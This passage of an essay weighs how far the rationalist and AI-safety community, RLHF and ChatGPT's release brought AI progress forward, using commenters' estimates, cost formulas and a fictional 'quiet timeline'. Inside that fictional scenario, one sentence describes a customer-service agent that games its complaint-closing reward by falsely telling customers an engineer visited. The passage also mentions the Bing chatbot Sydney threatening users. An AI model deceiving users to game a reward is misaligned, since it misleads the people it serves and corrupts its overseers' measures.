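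He also argued more generally that safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so we should expect them to cause only a small part of its progress. If they had held RLHF back, he thought, people would have underestimated language models for longer and then had to adjust more abruptly, a version of the hardware overhang.

Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by "a few days". He thought it would come one to four weeks later without the release of ChatGPT. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano thought a lasting increase of that size might bring powerful AI forward by a week or two. Habryka expected much of the money to go directly towards AGI, which he thought made each dollar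 count three to five times as much, and he estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

Neither man derived these guesses from data. The guesses also concern only when powerful AI arrives, and ChatGPT could have had a much larger effect on when big companies began to race.

Christiano's answer is also limited because both of his substitutes, Schulman's team and GPT-4, belonged to OpenAI. He may well be right that OpenAI would have built a popular chatbot without its safety researchers, but that doesn't show what would have happened without OpenAI. He thought a better argument for harm was that people motivated by safety had helped to train language models in the first place, as they had with GPT-3.

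Christiano also objected that Habryka's way of assigning credit would add up to far more than the total change in investment if it were applied to OpenAI's existence, the transformer, Microsoft's money and all the other causes. Another commenter pointed out that counterfactual effects can add up to more than the total. If a company needs both of its founders, removing either one removes the whole company, so their separate effects add up to twice the company. The same is true of any chain of necessary causes, including the one from Thiel's cheque to DeepMind to OpenAI.

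### Whether imitation would have been enough

In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT won about 73 per cent of comparisons against a model of the same size that had only learned to imitate the contractors' answers. That is a clear advantage, but imitation had already made GPT-3 considerably better. Christiano based his view partly on two models OpenAI sold in 2022, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which he thought differed only modestly. OpenAI had trained only the later one with full RLHF, but other commenters noted that the earlier one had learned from answers that human reviewers rated highly, so human preferences had influenced it too.

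A popular chatbot also has to avoid terrible answers, and its average quality may not show how well it does that. ChatGPT had about 13 million visitors a day in January 2023, according to a report quoted in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. If each visitor asked one question and one answer in 10,000 was offensive, there would be 1,300 offensive answers a day. One commenter suggested that RLHF helps much more with avoiding bad answers than with producing good ones, and that companies base release decisions mainly on the bad ones.

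Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, insulted and threatened some users in February 2023. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka thought Microsoft had accidentally tested the alternative to RLHF, and he concluded that this alternative was a product nobody could sell. In the comments on Christiano's post, another participant replied that Microsoft had probably just trained Sydney badly. Google's LaMDA, trained without RLHF, didn't repeat itself the way Sydney did.

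The published measurements support Habryka's view less than the example of Sydney seems to. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the prompt contained all the information it needed. But it produced less toxic text than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respectful answers, and it produced more when asked for toxic text. The least toxic model in the test was the one trained only to imitate example answers, although Ouyang's team suspected that its answers were often very short or broken. Human feedback made language models easier to sell, but it is less certain that it was necessary to sell them.

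### Google's instruction training and Character.AI

Google had another way to make models follow instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote more than 60 existing collections of language tasks as plain requests. Labelled film reviews, for example, could become requests to say whether the reviewer liked the film. They trained a model with 137 billion parameters, called FLAN, on these requests. On kinds of task FLAN hadn't been trained on, it beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tests when neither model was given worked examples.

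FLAN came out six months before the InstructGPT paper and used no human rankings. Ouyang and colleagues later trained GPT-3 on FLAN's tasks to compare the methods. The resulting model was about as good as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, and InstructGPT beat the FLAN-trained model 78 per cent of the time. FLAN's tasks mostly had answers that a computer could check, whereas OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas. Only about 18 per cent of their requests were for classification or answers to questions. A company that studied its users' requests could have corrected this mismatch without any theory of AI risk.

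Habryka said he would be more impressed by an RLHF team with no connection to Christiano's. Ouyang and colleagues list several earlier projects that used human feedback as a reward in translation, dialogue and story writing, which suggests that somebody would have developed the method further. Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained with human feedback and described in September 2022, is the closest parallel to ChatGPT, but it is less independent because Irving was one of its senior authors. DeepMind also didn't open it to the public.

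A chatbot from outside the network reached the public before ChatGPT. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had left Google late in 2021, frustrated by its reluctance to release their work, although Sundar Pichai personally asked them to stay, according to Contrary Research. Their start-up, Character.AI, opened a test version to everyone in September 2022, as ISPR's *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi* (2022) reported. Users could talk to imitations of famous people and were warned that everything the characters said was made up.

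Character.AI is good evidence that someone would have released a chatbot without OpenAI's example, since its founders had worked on conversational AI at Google for years. It also shows that a release wasn't enough to start a race, because anyone could use it for more than two months before ChatGPT came out, and Google didn't declare an emergency. Character.AI let people talk to an imitation of Elon Musk, which looked like entertainment, while ChatGPT answered the kinds of questions people normally typed into Google.

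### What the big companies did

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. At a Google staff meeting in December, an employee asked Pichai and Jeff Dean whether the company had missed an opportunity, given that it already had LaMDA (The Peak). By 22 December, the New York Times had reported that Google's management regarded ChatGPT as a "code red" threat to its search business (relayed in SiliconANGLE, *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot*, 2022). Pichai moved teams onto new AI products, and the company asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help (Tabahriti, *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*).

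Google launched a test version of its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). It also told staff to add generative AI within months to every major service with more than a billion users, according to The Decoder. Google eventually caught up, and in December 2025 Sam Altman declared his own "code red" over its Gemini models (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*).

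Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI in January 2023, which press reports put at $10 billion, and added a chatbot to Bing in February. The investment wasn't entirely a result of ChatGPT, because the two companies were reportedly in advanced talks about it in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Meta was already training LLaMA when ChatGPT came out, but Mark Zuckerberg announced a new group for generative AI products later, on 27 February 2023.

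Total spending on buildings and equipment was slower to change. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported spending about $31 billion in 2022, $32 billion in 2023 and $53 billion in 2024. Over the same years, Meta's reported spending fell from about $32 billion to $28 billion, then rose to $39 billion. Both companies could move existing money towards AI in 2023, so these totals don't reflect the full response. But the large increases came more than a year after ChatGPT's release, and by then GPT-4 and many paying customers had given the companies further reasons to spend.

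### How long Google would have waited

Google had kept LaMDA from the general public for eighteen months when ChatGPT came out, then launched Bard less than ten weeks later. That speed suggests that Google already had most of the technology and that its reluctance to release it was the main obstacle.

Pichai has given evidence for both sides. In October 2025 he said that Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. He said the chatbot still had many problems and people wouldn't have accepted it from Google. The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that the model hadn't had enough RLHF. If so, Habryka was right that RLHF affected what a large company was willing to release. But Pichai has an obvious interest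 in making the delay sound responsible and short, and critics found plenty of errors in Bard when Google released it.

Anthropic had trained a first version of its chatbot Claude by the summer of 2022 but kept it private, partly because it feared starting an AI race. Concern about AI risk therefore helped delay Claude's release, while research inspired by the same concern made ChatGPT's release easier.

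If OpenAI had kept ChatGPT private, another company would probably have released a widely used assistant within a few months to a year and a half. The lower end is Pichai's estimate, and the upper end assumes that Google's delay would have about doubled. Character.AI's growth might have shortened the wait by showing that people wanted to talk to such models. This range assumes that OpenAI had already published GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Without them, Google would have had less reason to think a chatbot was close to being useful, and could easily have taken years rather than a few months to release one.

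## Estimates of how much earlier frontier AI came

Nobody has measured how much the rationalist community sped up AI as a whole. The published figures are guesses, mostly by people in or close to the community. Several of them appeared in the comments on an announcement about office space.

*Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), by Oliver Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace, explains why they were closing a shared workspace in Berkeley. It includes the message in which Habryka claimed a "quite large" effect on when AI would arrive. He gave no number, but he had given a reason in an earlier message, from October 2022. He wrote that people worried about AGI seemed to be responsible for a very substantial fraction of the progress towards it, perhaps because thinking about AGI all day makes someone better at advancing it. He thought a second explanation, that the community simply attracts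 clever people who are open to strange ideas, was somewhat less likely.

If the community mainly attracted such people, the speed-up would be much smaller, since many of them would have gone into AI anyway. One commenter listed researchers who would have been working on AI without LessWrong, including Sutskever, Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Schmidhuber and Hassabis. That is surely right about all six, but it doesn't show who would have funded them or what they would have built.

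### From a few days to ten years

Another commenter had the impression that Habryka believed in a speed-up of more than a decade, and asked him about it. In the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka called an expected speed-up (the average over all possibilities, weighted by likelihood) of a decade "quite extreme" and gave a speed-up that long perhaps a 3 per cent chance. He reasoned that, unless chips stopped improving, today's methods would become cheap enough within ten years for somebody to try them. A different commenter, who was "very angry" about what had happened, put the expected speed-up at around five years. Someone else was surprised that the figure was so low, having thought that people had 10 to 40 years in mind.

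An average wait of five years doesn't fit very well with a 3 per cent chance of waiting ten. If somebody else is equally likely each year to supply the missing push, an average wait of five years implies a nearly 14 per cent chance of waiting more than ten. For that chance to be 3 per cent, the average wait would have to be just under three years, with an even chance of waiting less than two.

The commenter who had asked the question gave the most detailed reasoning in the discussion. This person expected a world without rationalists to reach AGI less than four years after ours, even if the rationalists had given AGI research a ten-year head start. Gamers would still have paid for better graphics cards, and as the cards got cheaper, more people could have afforded to try a large model, until one of them persuaded an investor. The commenter had once worked on fringe AI projects for fun and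 expected to have been one of the people who noticed the opportunity. Four years leaves time for one or two more generations of chips and for engineering steps that have to be done in sequence.

An even lower guess, from a later discussion, is that without Yudkowsky, Bostrom and any direct replacement for them, AI progress in 2025 would have been perhaps six months to a year behind where it actually was. A critic replied that this treats technology as predetermined, and asked whether Microsoft and Facebook would have focused on language models, given their goals. Facebook's record before 2022 supports this objection, but Google's supports the original guess.

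One estimate concerns the effect of a single company. In a 2023 exchange, one participant guessed that over about nine months Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, mainly because OpenAI had probably released ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner to stay ahead. The other participant doubted that releasing a product some months early would bring world-transforming AI forward by the same amount. They disagreed partly about investors. If investors respond to the first impressive product they see, an early release brings investment forward. If they respond to how capable the best systems are, delaying ChatGPT would have changed little as long as GPT-4 came out on schedule. The sceptic guessed that the truth was somewhere in between.

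The table adds three narrower estimates by Cottier, Habryka and Christiano.

| Who and when | Influence removed | What would have come later | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry commenter, 2023 | Rationalists and people close to them | AGI | About 5 years on average |
| Reply to the question for Habryka, 2023 | The same | AGI | 3% chance of more than 10 years |
| Commenter who asked the question, 2023 | The same, assuming a 10-year head start | AGI | Less than 4 years |
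| Commenter, 2025 | Yudkowsky, Bostrom and any replacement | The AI of 2025 | 6 to 12 months |
| Participant in an exchange, 2023 | Anthropic | Advanced AI | 3 to 5 months |
| Cottier, 2022 | OpenAI's unusually early GPT-3 | A model like GPT-3 | 5 to 17 months |
| Habryka, 2023 | $10 billion of extra investment after ChatGPT | Powerful AI | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Christiano, 2023 | His own work on RLHF and early language models | Powerful AI | A few days |

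Averaging these figures would be a mistake, because they are based on removing different things and refer to different dates. They are all judgements, and only Cottier's comes from an explicit calculation, with weights he chose himself. The people making them also have feelings about the answer. Someone who regrets the community's influence or is proud of it may exaggerate it, while someone who helped build language models has a reason to hope it was small.

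### Waiting for the price to fall

A simple model of cost shows how sensible people can arrive at such different numbers. Suppose a project costs *C*, the next willing buyer would pay only *B*, and the cost falls by a factor *g* every year. After *t* years the project costs *C*/*g*ᵗ. The buyer goes ahead when that reaches *B*, so

delay = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*g*).

For GPT-3, a common estimate of *C* is $4.6 million, which the cloud company Lambda calculated in 2020 from the lowest rental prices it could find. Nobody knows *B*, but T5, the largest language model Google had published by then, is a rough guide. Brown and colleagues calculated that T5 took about a tenth as much computation as GPT-3, so at the same price per operation it would have cost roughly $0.5 million.

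The delay then depends heavily on *g*. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022) that the computation a dollar buys had doubled about every two and a half years, which makes *g* 1.32. If cheaper chips were the only improvement, the next buyer would have waited 8 years. If better algorithms also reduce the computation needed, *g* could be about 4, and the wait would be 1.6 years.

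| What gets better | *g* | *C* = $4.6m, *B* = $0.5m | *C* = $4.6m, *B* = $2m | *C* = $12m, *B* = $0.5m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 1.32 | 8.0 years | 3.0 years | 11.4 years |
| Chips, and algorithms slowly | 2 | 3.2 years | 1.2 years | 4.6 years |
| Chips, and algorithms quickly | 4 | 1.6 years | 0.6 years | 2.3 years |

The last column uses Rethink Priorities' higher estimate of what GPT-3's final training run cost. The table covers nearly every guess about the rationalists' influence, so the same formula can give six months or a decade without absurd assumptions.

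The weakest assumption is that the buyer's budget, *B*, stays fixed. In 2019 Google might have spent ten times what it did on the language model T5 if somebody had asked. Budgets also grow. If the buyer's budget rises by a factor *h* every year, the delay becomes ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*g* · *h*). Counting only improvements in chips, and with a budget that doubles every year, the delay falls from eight years to 2.3. Spending on the largest training runs grew at least that fast in the 2010s, although some of the record runs were by DeepMind and OpenAI.

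### Who would have improved the algorithms

The choice between the top and bottom rows of the table comes down to whether algorithms would have kept improving without the rationalist-linked labs.

The high value of *g* relies on *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They collected more than 200 published results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated how much computation each year's methods needed to predict text equally well. The amount halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months means a 2.8-fold reduction each year, and multiplying 2.8 by 1.32 for cheaper chips gives about 3.7, or roughly 4.

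Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where this progress came from in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They calculated that Ho's estimate amounts to a 22,000-fold gain over the whole period. They took well-known improvements out of small models one at a time and measured how much worse the models got. Together, these improvements accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other improvements described in published research added less than another tenfold, so the compute needed to train small models had fallen by at most a factor of a hundred.

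Most of the missing gain came from replacing recurrent networks with transformers, and it appears only in large models. Suppose a recurrent network's loss falls as *C*^(−*b*), where *C* is now the computation used in training, and a transformer's falls slightly faster, as *C*^(−*b*′). To match a transformer trained with *C* operations, the recurrent network needs *k* · *C*^(*b*′/*b*) operations, where *k* is a constant. The transformer's advantage is therefore

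*k* · *C*^(*b*′/*b* − 1),

which grows with *C*. If *b* were 0.05 and *b*′ were 0.06 (invented figures), every hundredfold increase in computation would make the advantage 2.5 times larger. A group that trained only small models would have seen a modest improvement and could easily have missed how good the transformer was.

The largest gain, the transformer, came from Google, and no one has found a rationalist role in it, so a world without the rationalists would very probably have had it too. But a company waiting in 2020 for GPT-3 to get cheaper already had the transformer and couldn't gain from it a second time. Without the transformer, the remaining gain is a hundredfold over eleven years, or a factor of about 1.5 a year. Combined with cheaper chips, that makes *g* about 2, the middle row of the table, which gives a delay of 3.2 years.

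DeepMind's correction of OpenAI's rule for dividing computation between model size and training text was the other improvement that Gundlach's team found to matter more at larger scale. Without OpenAI, the mistaken rule might never have existed. A later lab that followed Baidu's earlier work instead would probably have built a smaller model, trained it on more text and matched GPT-3 with less computation. That would shorten the wait, but it is hard to estimate by how much.

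The price of copying GPT-3 fell faster than the rate in the middle row. Based on Rethink Priorities' figures for GPT-3 and Meta's copy of it, the price fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, mostly because of better chips. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu measured performance on ordinary arithmetic, but Nvidia's newer chips had special circuits for multiplying matrices, which made them much better value for training than for most other work. At *g* = 2.7, the delay in the first column would be 2.2 years.

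So the very long delays look unlikely for a model like GPT-3. An eight-year delay assumes that chips improved at only their general rate, that nobody outside a few labs found a better way to train a network, and that Google's budget for language models stayed at its 2019 level. The short delays also rest on a favourable assumption, that as much work would have gone into cheaper ways to train language models without GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Thousands of people started that work because those two had shown that such models were worth training.

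### Starting late with better chips

Delaying GPT-3 by two or three years would not necessarily delay AGI by the same amount. On one view, the gap between the first good language models and AGI is fairly constant, because these models are impressive and useful enough to attract funding for whatever comes next. In that case, a three-year delay to GPT-3 would also delay AGI by three years.

A hardware overhang would shrink the gap, however, because a company that discovered in 2023 that large language models work could immediately build one much bigger than GPT-3.

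Suppose that the largest training runs grow by a factor *s* a year in our world, and that a late world starts *D* years behind but grows by a larger factor *r*. When both have increased their computation *x*-fold, the late world is still behind by

*D* − ln(*x*) · (1/ln(*s*) − 1/ln(*r*)).

With *s* = 4, a thousandfold increase takes our world about five years. With *r* = 10, the late world does it in three. If it started three years behind, it is now one year behind. (I chose these rates only to show the effect.)

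### A quiet timeline

A fictional alternative history written in 2025 follows this pattern closely. In it, nobody worries about AGI, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. Google Brain, Microsoft and a few Chinese labs develop neural networks for translation, advertising and traffic control. The transformer still comes out of work on translation, but nobody talks about general intelligence or about making models ever larger.

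In a scenario without the rationalist community, cloud companies start to offer language models in 2021, with abilities between those of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and market them as ordinary infrastructure. Hardly anyone pays for human feedback, because it is expensive and customers can block offensive words themselves. Hobbyists are the first to train on much more text, using stolen datasets, and the big firms quietly copy them. In 2025 a telecoms company apologises and adds a dashboard after its automated agent, rewarded for closing complaints, starts falsely telling customers that an engineer has already visited.

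Large-scale training begins only then, on much better chips. In the table, the dates in the second column come from the story.

| Milestone | Quiet timeline | Our world | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large language models on sale | 2021, weaker than GPT-3 | 2020 | More than a year |
| Computation at the level of GPT-3.5 | 2025 | 2022 | About 3 years |
| Models as large as GPT-4 | 2026 | 2023 | About 3 years |
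| Models at the level of GPT-6 | Start of 2027, for internal use | September 2026 | About 4 months |

OpenAI hadn't released GPT-6 when the story appeared, so the last row compares a guess with a real product. In the story, the quiet world has more or less caught up by 2028, and people start to take safety seriously when automated systems already run much of the economy. The writer argues that a late start might give people little extra time and leave them less prepared.

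The writer also cautions that none of this is evidence, and some of the figures are implausible. In the scenario, training sets grow from trillions of word fragments to quintillions within months, a millionfold increase that would need far more text than people have ever written. A model the size of GPT-4 costs a few million dollars in 2026, compared with a hundred million or more in our world. At $5 million, the cost would have fallen twentyfold in the four years since GPT-4 was trained in 2022. Chips improving by 32 per cent a year would account for only a threefold fall, so better algorithms and specialised chips would have to account for the rest, in a world where few people were working on either.

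The story also removes more than the rationalists, since Hassabis and Legg had their own reasons for wanting to build AGI. A reader suggested another way frontier AI could have arrived sooner in the story's world. Companies selling artificial companions would have wanted them to converse better, and users would soon have asked the companions to write essays and check homework, which would have pushed the companies towards larger models.

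### What could prevent a late world from catching up

Better chips speed up only the work that was held back by a lack of chips. Some discoveries have to be made in sequence, because researchers need the result of one experiment to think of the next. Suppose our world took from 2010 to 2020 to reach some milestone, and four of those ten years went on sequential discoveries. A world that starts in 2020 with all the chips it needs would reach the milestone in 2024, four years later than ours. If eight of the ten years went on sequential discoveries, it would get there in 2028. The guess of less than 48 months is therefore right only if sequential discoveries took less than four years.

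Some advances in language models had to wait for larger models, while others could have come earlier. Training with human feedback was delayed mostly by scale, since Christiano had to put it aside until language models improved. The first transformers took so little compute to train that researchers could have invented them a good deal earlier. If frontier AI had started later, its developers would have inherited some of these discoveries from people working on translation and search, but they would still have had to make the ones that depend on seeing what a very large model does.

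The other difficulty is that progress in hardware depended partly on demand for large models. Gamers would have paid for better graphics cards anyway, and Nvidia added its matrix circuits in 2017, before anyone had built a large language model, because enough customers were already training neural networks. But gamers don't need enormous amounts of memory or the fast networking that connects thousands of chips into one machine. Companies have paid for those to train and run large models.

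The quiet timeline avoids a chip shortage through a convenient accident. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. In the story, pandemic shortages and pressure from European regulators lead it to license its technology to several other firms, so there are plenty of factories when demand arrives. Without that accident, a company that decided in 2027 to spend billions on training would have to wait for chips, because a new chip factory takes several years to build.
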